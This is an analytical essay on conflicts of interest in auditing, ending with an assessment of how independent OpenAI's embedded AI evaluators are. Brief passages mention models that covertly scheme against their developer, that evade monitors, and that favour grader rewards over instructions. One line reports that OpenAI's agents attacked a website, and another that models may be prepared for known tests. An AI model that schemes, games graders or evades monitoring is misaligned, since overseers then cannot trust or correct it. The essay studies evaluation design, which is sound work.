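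In February 2025 Adalytics, a small firm that analyses online advertising, reported finding advertisements for large companies and the US government on an image-sharing site that had hosted child sexual abuse images. Some of the advertisements carried the verification firms' code. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to both verification firms and both certifying bodies, and asked the certifiers how companies they had certified could have let this happen. IAS replied that it had zero tolerance for illegal activity and was reviewing the allegations.

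The next month, Adalytics reported that the verification firms had also failed to keep advertisements away from bots, including some that openly identify themselves as bots. DoubleVerify called the report inaccurate and misleading. It said that when an advertisement does reach a bot, it later removes that view from the total the advertiser pays for. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation in May 2025. Adalytics has its own commercial interest, since it sells analysis to advertisers who doubt what they are getting.

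DoubleVerify's distinction is fair, because an advertiser that didn't pay for a bot's view has lost little. But an advertiser that thought it was buying a barrier against bots misunderstood the service, and a seal would not have corrected that. Advertisers can also easily comply with a rule requiring a certified verifier without improving where their ads appear. An advertiser could get more protection by buying space only on a short list of sites that its staff have looked at. Like the design change in the bank example, this would earn a verification firm much less.

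### Hendrycks, Gray Swan and SB 1047

AI safety had a similar controversy in 2024, involving less money and lasting a much shorter time. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. (A sponsor in California is an outside group that proposes or promotes a bill.) He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models and sells protection for them. The company launched publicly that July, while legislators were still considering the bill.

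Critics pointed out that the bill could bring Gray Swan customers. Hendrycks announced the same month that he was giving up his stake and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to give up theirs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his objection that it imposed strict standards based on a model's size without properly accounting for whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

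Hendrycks kept supporting the bill after he gave up his shares, which is some evidence that they had not been his reason. Giving them up ended his conflict of interest but couldn't undo any advice he had given while he held them, so it would have been better to do it before drafting began. Investors who opposed the bill had the same kind of conflict, since they owned parts of companies that it might have regulated. These conflicts don't show whether annual audits were a good idea.

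### Who is asking for AI audits now

Newsom signed two other bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and the state has until January 2028 to certify them, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from carrying out the audits the law covers. Both laws determine who may do the work if other laws require it, but neither imposes a general requirement to audit AI systems. Approval under either law is worth a good deal to the firms that receive it.

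Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes SB 813's sponsor, Fathom, as a non-profit policy advocate. Would-be auditors also supported the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, among the supporters.

The amendments that the committee proposed that month favoured accountants. The bill had reserved a seat on a new seven-member standards commission for the president of the state board that regulates accountants. The amendments gave that seat to a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience providing assurance services for AI. Two more seats were for businesses that develop or deploy AI. In that version, three of the seven members would have come from professions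 or businesses that stood to sell audits or be audited.

Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators.

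The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, publishes its own standard, arranges audits against it and offers cover to companies that pass. A law requiring audits or insurance could increase demand for all three. But an insurer pays when an agent it has covered does damage, so it loses money if the audits are too lenient. It therefore has more reason to be strict than an auditor who only collects a fee, at least for the kinds of harm its policies cover.

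The largest developers now support compulsory audits as well. OpenAI backed both California laws, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law SB 315. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing of the largest models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on one developer. Three months later Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, which gives it a stake in how legislators define a qualified evaluator.

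The Illinois law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it doesn't fit well with the theory that big developers want audits because small rivals couldn't afford them. A developer that expects an audit law anyway has a simpler reason to support one early, which is to influence what the auditors will check.

Trade associations whose members would bear the cost opposed the California bills. The Business Software Alliance argued that separate state rules would fragment standards while national and international ones were still developing. That may well be true, though one would expect the group to argue it given its members' interests.

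The usual conflict-of-interest rules do little about this kind of lobbying. An early version of the California Legislature's *AB 1405* would have barred auditors from auditing companies in which they had a financial interest, with specified exceptions. That would stop an auditor from going easy on a company it partly owns, but an auditor with no such stake could still lobby for audits to be mandatory for every company.

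### Would the rule accept another remedy?

A legislator who hears from a vendor can ask whether the proposed rule would accept a remedy the vendor does not sell. It helps to ask separately about competitors' products and about other ways of reducing the harm, because a rule can allow any vendor's scanner and still require a scanner.

| Rule | Would a competitor do? | Would another kind of remedy do? |
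|---|---|---|
| EU proposal of 2022 | Yes, and a new EU centre would have offered free software | Only until the service received an order to scan |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, any auditor that met the standards | No, the audit was compulsory |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, any suitable third party | No, the audit is compulsory |
| Draft federal bill, June 2026 | Only organisations with a federal licence | No, verification would be compulsory |
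| California's AB 1405 | Only registered auditors, from 2029 | The law does not itself require an audit |

The EU proposal did fairly well, because it named no product and let a service first try to reduce the risk in other ways, such as by making it harder for strangers to contact children. But once an authority had issued an order, a service could not have satisfied it through redesign. The wider the scope of the orders, the more services would have needed a classifier like Thorn's.

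A "no" in the last column is less worrying for audits than for scanners, because an audit checks whatever measures the developer has chosen, and the developer can still choose a design change over a filter. A later audit standard could remove that choice. If it required companies to have a guardrail, rather than to show that outsiders can't make their agents leak data, the bank would have to buy the filter even if it had removed the chatbot's access to the records.

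SB 813, as amended in July, offered some protection against a standard that suits only one firm. It directed the commission to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, as long as they met California's own. A legislator could also ask whether tests by a government body such as AISI would count. An auditing firm that objects should have to explain why. It may have a good reason, perhaps that AISI tests models and not a company's procedures.

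A rule can fail this test and still be a good rule. A law that requires smoke alarms allows no substitute, and the manufacturers' support is no argument against it. A requirement to match known abuse images may be similar, since no other measure obviously does the same job. Passing the test is also weak evidence of good motives, because a dominant firm can welcome competitors at little risk. The test is useful mainly because an advocate can answer it by pointing to the text of the rule, whereas nobody can check an assurance of good intentions.

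### What regulators lose by shutting vendors out

Barring anyone with a product from advising on the rules would be a mistake, as the Commission's position in 2020 shows. In most countries, almost nobody may lawfully possess the images needed to build or test a classifier for child abuse. If the Commission had refused to speak to Thorn and Microsoft, it would have known very little about what the software could do and might have demanded something impossible.

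AI auditing has few experts. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the field "virtually non-existent" in their letter opposing AB 1405, saying it lacked common standards and enough people. The Chamber also objected to SB 813, arguing that "no seven individuals" could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists. Many of those specialists work for companies with an interest in the result, so relying on them would spread the conflicts more widely without removing them.

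Excluding only the vendors would also leave the regulated companies as the best-informed participants. In the Commission's public consultation, only 12.5% of service providers' responses supported a duty to detect known images, and 6% supported one for new images or grooming. The providers had good arguments about cost and encryption, but they also stood to save money by avoiding compulsory scanning. If the Commission had heard from Google and Meta but not from Thorn, its evidence would have had a different bias.

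A regulator can take evidence from vendors without letting them vote on the standard or write it. The SB 813 amendments partly followed this approach by requiring the commission to consult auditors, developers, academics and consumer groups as appropriate, but they also put an accountant on the commission. How a law should choose and pay the auditors is a separate and harder problem.

The Commission could have kept Thorn's help and avoided most of the trouble. It could have published Thorn's submissions alongside the proposal, with any real trade secrets removed. It could also have asked a police laboratory that lawfully holds abuse images to test the classifier on a realistic mix of those images and innocent family photographs. The test would have taken some months, a short time compared with the more than four years the EU has now spent arguing about what services should scan for.

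## What audit markets show about who pays the auditor

In most markets with mandatory audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois's SB 315 leaves this auditee-pays arrangement in place for AI developers. Other industries have worked this way for decades, and in several of them researchers have compared auditors' reports with the facts. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in western India.

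### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings.

The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper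 audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They changed the rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits at about half of the plants, chosen at random.

| | Usual system | Trial system |
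|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Size of the fee | Whatever the two sides agree, about 24,000 rupees on average | A fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings |
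| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The repeat tests, or back-checks, covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. The colleges audited a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

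In the second year, the researchers scored auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so paying for accuracy did not make the audits more expensive.

### False reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to back-check plants still under the usual system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants' readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, as within the legal limit. They had put 73% of all readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings. Figures slightly below the limit were presumably safe to invent because they satisfied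 the client without looking too good.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The trial system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the trial system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

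Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The share of readings these firms reported as within the limit was about 18 percentage points lower at trial plants than at ordinary ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors, and an auditor's good record under one contract may be a poor guide to its conduct under another.

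About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower in the trial group. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could have been chance. The estimate depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

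The reductions came from plants far above the limit, so the share of readings within it hardly changed. Accurate audits changed only what these plants did, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on large violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 50% over.

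Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which change made the difference

Every plant in the trial group got all the changes, so comparing the two groups shows only what the changes achieved together. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted some would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without any checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If the plant still chooses its auditor, back-checks give only a weak reason to be strict, because a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

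Reported pollution at the trial plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, when the auditors' bonus for accuracy began. The plants are unlikely to have suddenly become dirtier, so the auditors had probably become more truthful. But the bonus started for every auditor in the trial at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the jump.

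There is weaker evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Auditors did not expect them at ordinary plants. After the colleges checked one of an audit firm's clients late in the second year, the firm reported more accurately at ordinary plants, apparently because it had realised that checks could happen there too.

The trial doesn't show that part of the package would work on its own. For example, a central fund that pays evaluators is a sensible idea, but the trial did not test one in which the audited company still chose who received the money. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues note that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Research money funded the pool, so the trial couldn't show how plants would react to a levy.

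### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The two main American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to rely on fees from investors who used the ratings. In 1970 Moody's switched to charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, only Moody's charged issuers, while both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

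*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's standards would not obviously explain that pattern.

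Higher ratings can also be more accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Companies they rated more optimistically also tended to be more profitable later. Bonsall's explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information. AI developers could make the same argument, since an evaluator they hire may see internal models and records that they would not show to an unaffiliated one.

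Both findings can be true, since S&P may have learned more about its new clients and also given them the benefit of the doubt. Finding out which effect is larger in a given market requires knowing what happened to the borrowers afterwards.

*Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Becker and Baghai, 2018) uses data from India, where a 2010 rule made rating agencies report what rated companies paid them for other services, such as consulting. The paper compares different agencies' ratings of the same company between 2010 and 2015. An agency that had sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that had not (a notch is one step on the rating scale). Among these clients, those that paid more got higher ratings.

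The agencies' consulting clients defaulted much more often than other companies with the same rating, and the gap widened with the fees they paid. If the agencies had learned through consulting that these clients were safer than they looked, the clients should have defaulted no more often than the others. The difference is hard to explain except as leniency. It could be tested only because the agencies had to disclose the payments and defaults are public.

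Having investors pay for ratings again might not remove the problem. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou found that neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid ratings were reliably stricter or more accurate. S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

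An investor who already owns a bond doesn't want its rating to fall. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the position of their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who might examine the rating. Likewise, even if the developer did not pay for an AI evaluation, somebody would need to be able to check it.

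### Competition for clients

Regulators have often hoped that more competition would make rating agencies better. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the growth of Fitch, a third agency, to test this. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

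Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at separating safe companies from risky ones. In one of the paper's estimates, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade. That ratio fell to 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

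Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation because a good one brings future earnings. If competition is going to reduce those earnings, the agency has less to lose by pleasing a client today. They considered other explanations, such as that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hardest to predict, and found little support.

Becker and Milbourn's finding is still in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth, allowing for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Evidence from Japan partly supports Becker and Milbourn. HKUST (2023) summarises a study in which S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose, relative to its ratings elsewhere, after a local rival won recognition from American regulators and weakened S&P's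 position. The summary does not establish that the Japanese ratings also became less accurate, which is the other half of Becker and Milbourn's claim.

Car inspections are a simpler case, because the driver wants only one result. In New York, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state sets the test fee, so garages can't compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage that fails a car can therefore lose much more than the $11 or $27 fee, since repair work on one car can be worth over $2,000 a year.

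Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of 93%. That means about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed now passed. The effect is small, but Bennett and colleagues give good evidence that it reflects cheating. Nearby competitors made no difference to garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. They also made almost no difference for cars from model year 2001 onwards, for which a stricter testing rule made the results harder to manipulate. New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones, presumably because they needed customers more.

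*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a far larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area. About half of the more than 50 local markets studied had only one firm. In 13 markets, the government let in more firms. In data from over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, a new competitor raised the chance of passing at an existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected only about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

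The effect in Chile was strongest where a firm had no competitor before, and further entrants added little. That would explain the small effect in New York, where nearly every garage already had rivals within drivers' reach. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several inspection firms. Pass rates in the 13 markets started to rise at least six months before the new competitor arrived, which suggests that the existing firms were already building a reputation for easy passes.

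Barahona and colleagues conclude that the government should give each area to a single firm, chosen by competitive tender, or assign each driver to a particular station. Both remedies stop drivers from shopping around, as random assignment did for the audited plants in Gujarat. The researchers found little sign that service suffered without competition, except that inspections took longer, which may just mean that the inspectors were doing them properly.

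These findings are a reason for caution about plans to improve AI auditing by attracting more firms. If developers can choose among the new firms, some may compete by being easier to satisfy. Any such effect would probably be largest in the early years, while there are still few evaluators. The field does need more people, though, and a developer with only one possible evaluator could not replace that evaluator if its work was poor.

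Pass marks can also encourage manipulation. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The number of results also dropped sharply at the limit, much like the readings in Gujarat. A cluster of AI test results just on the safe side of a developer's own threshold would be similarly suspicious, although the developer might have honestly improved the model until it passed.

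### Arthur Andersen and the sale of consulting

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, and also earned substantial fees from selling it other services. An auditor in that position risks losing both streams of income if it challenges the accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. As Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* recounts, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then severely restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit.

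The Act also created an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates those auditors and sets fines. But it still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, and that Congress did not adopt the idea.

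According to Money and Banking, the restrictions on consulting seem to be working. Research on whether consulting fees lower audit quality has given mixed results, and the question is hard to study. When a company buys advice from its auditor, the auditor might be lenient, or the advice might have improved the accounts. Investors usually can't tell which, because an undiscovered misstatement looks the same as a correct figure. The Indian ratings are more informative because defaults eventually show which companies were risky. They suggest that the conflict is real, though rating bonds is a different job from auditing accounts.

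### Bias without intent

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings did so knowingly, but many biased audits are probably less deliberate. In 2006, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman proposed that conflicts of interest work mainly through "moral seduction", in which professionals drift towards their clients' view without realising how far they have moved. Once an auditor accepts one generous interpretation that seems defensible, the next seems like a small step. In earlier work cited by Duflo and colleagues, Bazerman and others went further and argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

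If that is right, punishing dishonesty will miss much of the problem, because most of the auditors concerned don't think they are being dishonest. Codes of ethics and signed declarations of independence have the same weakness. Changing auditors' circumstances should work better, for example by cutting their ties with the client or having someone else repeat the audit.

The Gujarat results fit this advice but can't confirm the theory behind it, because measuring the dust in a chimney leaves little room for sincere misjudgment. The theory applies best to work that requires interpretation, such as deciding whether a company's debts will be repaid or how serious a fault in an AI model is. The results do show that auditors who have been reporting falsely can start reporting truthfully when their incentives change, which is more hopeful than the claim that impartiality is impossible. Back-checks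 could help with sincere errors too, if a second person can judge the same question without knowing the first person's answer.

### Audits of large online platforms

The nearest existing model for compulsory AI audits is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks how well the platform meets its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks to society.

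Article 37 deals with several of the conflicts described above. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. The fee may not depend on the result. An auditor may not serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, and Article 37 does not require anybody to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests. The usual system in Gujarat was similar in those respects. It limited consecutive audits to three years, compared with ten under Article 37, yet auditors still falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as within the pollution limit. Platform auditors have more to lose from a scandal than small Indian audit firms do, so their reports may well be better, but the independence rules alone are not strong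 evidence of that.

The work also requires more judgement than measuring pollution does. An auditor has to decide, for example, whether a platform has taken reasonable steps against the spread of disinformation. Two competent auditors could disagree about that even if neither had any reason to favour the platform.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

AI evaluators face the same basic incentive, and it may be stronger for them because they have far fewer possible clients than an audit firm in Gujarat had. The evidence on consulting is relevant too, because an evaluator that also sells a developer training data, advice or capability tests is in much the same position as the Indian rating agencies.

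The Gujarat trial's approach to measurement applies only partly to AI. The trial worked because two people could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney and expect similar readings. Some AI tests are nearly as repeatable. If an evaluator reports the attack success rate on a fixed set of requests, with a fixed number of tries, a second tester can run the same attacks on the same version of the model. Nobody can measure as reliably whether a model would deceive its owner in some future situation, or whether a developer's safety plan is good enough. Paying evaluators for accuracy would reward them only for answers that someone can check, and might draw their effort away from the other questions.

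It is also harder to check an AI evaluator's predictions against later events than a rating agency's. Companies default often enough for researchers to compare the agency's predictions with what happened. Severe AI accidents have been much rarer, and a model that never causes one may still have been unsafe. Developers also replace their models so often that a model may be out of use before anyone can test a prediction about it.

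Random assignment needs a large enough group of auditors. In both years of the trial, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and many of them have already worked for the leading developers, so assigning them at random would break fewer ties. An evaluator may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, as it is for company accounts. But a longer assignment gives the evaluator time to adopt the client's point of view, particularly if the evaluator's staff work inside the company.

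Back-checks also require access. The engineering colleges could visit a plant and take their own samples because the regulator backed them. A second tester of an unreleased AI model needs the developer to provide the same version under the same conditions, and the developer can refuse unless the law requires it. The trial also did not solve the problem of advance notice. Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI developer may likewise know which tests are coming and prepare the model for them.

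Finally, the Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the dirtiest plants cleaned up because accurate reports made those penalties more likely. A developer that commissions an evaluation voluntarily can release the model even if the report is accurate and alarming. Customers or investors might punish it, but only if the evaluator is free to publish what it found.

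## Judging whether an AI evaluator is independent

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations whose staff would work inside the company as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents all four as evaluating its models independently. But their ties to OpenAI are very different, so a reader deciding how far to trust their reports has to look at each organisation separately.

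The programme followed promises AI companies made in September. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had said it would accept embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) offers criteria for judging whether an evaluator is independent. It is an open letter with over 100 signatories, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups. Under the letter, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant business with them. The evaluator should also accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings, though an ordinary fixed fee would be acceptable.

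The four assessors have different jobs. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models secretly undermine attempts to align or control them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use its own software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training.

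### Five ties and where to find them

An evaluator's fees are often hard to look up, though easy to ask about. An evaluator may say who paid for a project in the announcement or on its funding page. American non-profits also file public tax returns, but these appear long after the work and usually omit donors' names. A private company may publish nothing about its customers.

Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. METR, also a non-profit, says it takes no funding from frontier labs. Groups that say this may not count free computing as funding, so it is worth asking them. Apollo and Goodfire are companies, and it is unknown whether OpenAI pays them for this work. If it pays them a fixed fee, they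 would still meet the letter's condition on payment, though evidence from audit markets suggests that a fixed fee can also affect independence.

Equity can link an evaluator to a developer in several ways. The developer may own part of the evaluator, an evaluator's employee may still hold shares from a previous job at the developer, or one investor may own part of both. Evaluators usually name their main investors when they raise money, and venture funds list many of their holdings online. Employees' shareholdings are rarely public, so anyone commissioning an evaluation should ask each person who will work on it for a signed statement of their shareholdings.

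Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in January 2026. It explained that demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). None of the ten investors it named is a frontier developer, but a reader would still have to find out whether any of them owns shares in one.

Apollo also reserved a board seat for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could overrule him on an ordinary majority vote. Apollo planned to add a second mission seat once the board grew to six.

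Goodfire has more complicated ties. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. The Information later reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

That refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's founders value their freedom. But Goodfire may hope for another offer, and a damning report about the possible buyer would probably make one less likely. Anthropic's investment might give Goodfire a slight reason to be hard on OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how strong either interest is, so they shouldn't assume that the two cancel out.

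If an evaluator also sells the developer other products, that tie is often the easiest to find, because sellers advertise their products. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the company's announcement of its work at OpenAI, appears under a banner advertising Watcher, its monitoring tool. Apollo said in January that it would first offer its monitoring product to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents. OpenAI fits that description, but it is not known whether OpenAI is a customer.

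Even if OpenAI buys nothing, selling Watcher, a monitoring product, gives Apollo a commercial incentive to find fault with OpenAI's monitoring. One of the claims Apollo is testing is that the reasoning behind a model's subversion would be detectable. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring misses that reasoning would be good publicity for Apollo.

Goodfire's assessment also demonstrates its product. Transluce's website lists a product too, Docent, which analyses the behaviour of AI agents, so Transluce's independence depends partly on whether any developer pays to use Docent.

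Joint research is a related tie, which readers can find in the author lists of papers. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly tested training methods that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo will therefore be judging training that may be based partly on their joint work. But that work has also produced results that OpenAI can't have welcomed. It showed that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

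Readers can trace staff moves between organizations through team pages, board lists and professional networking sites. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. These roles tie METR and Transluce to each other, though not to OpenAI, which matters to anyone who counts their reports as two separate opinions.

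Former employees don't always favor the company they left. Kokotajlo, for example, publicly criticized OpenAI after leaving it in 2024. An evaluator's employee who hopes to join OpenAI next year is probably a greater concern, for the reason the European Ombudsman gave in the case of the Europol official who moved to Thorn. OpenAI's programme has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods, which normally bar people from certain work for a time after they change employers. A reader should check whom the rules bind and for how long.

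Transluce's agreement requires OpenAI's approval for embedded staff and lets OpenAI screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A company has good reason to check who will read its unreleased models' output, but the arrangement also lets OpenAI decide which conflicts count. OpenAI will naturally worry about an assessor's ties to Anthropic or Google, while the public mainly needs to know about ties to OpenAI.

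An evaluator's dependence on access that the developer can withdraw is the hardest tie to see from outside, because no money changes hands. One sign is repeat work for the same developer, which appears in system cards and on evaluators' own lists. Apollo Research red-teamed for OpenAI in its early days, before OpenAI released a tool that lets customers adapt its models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

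Transluce has this tie even though it takes no fee. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so Transluce will probably be writing its report while negotiating the next assessment. That access could matter more than a fee to a non-profit that wants to study what goes on inside AI companies.

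### Who decides what to examine and publish

An evaluator with no ties to the developer can still give a misleading picture if the developer chooses what the evaluator sees and may publish. Readers can check for this in the agreement between the two, or in the evaluator's summary of it.

Transluce's staff will see "select" alignment tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

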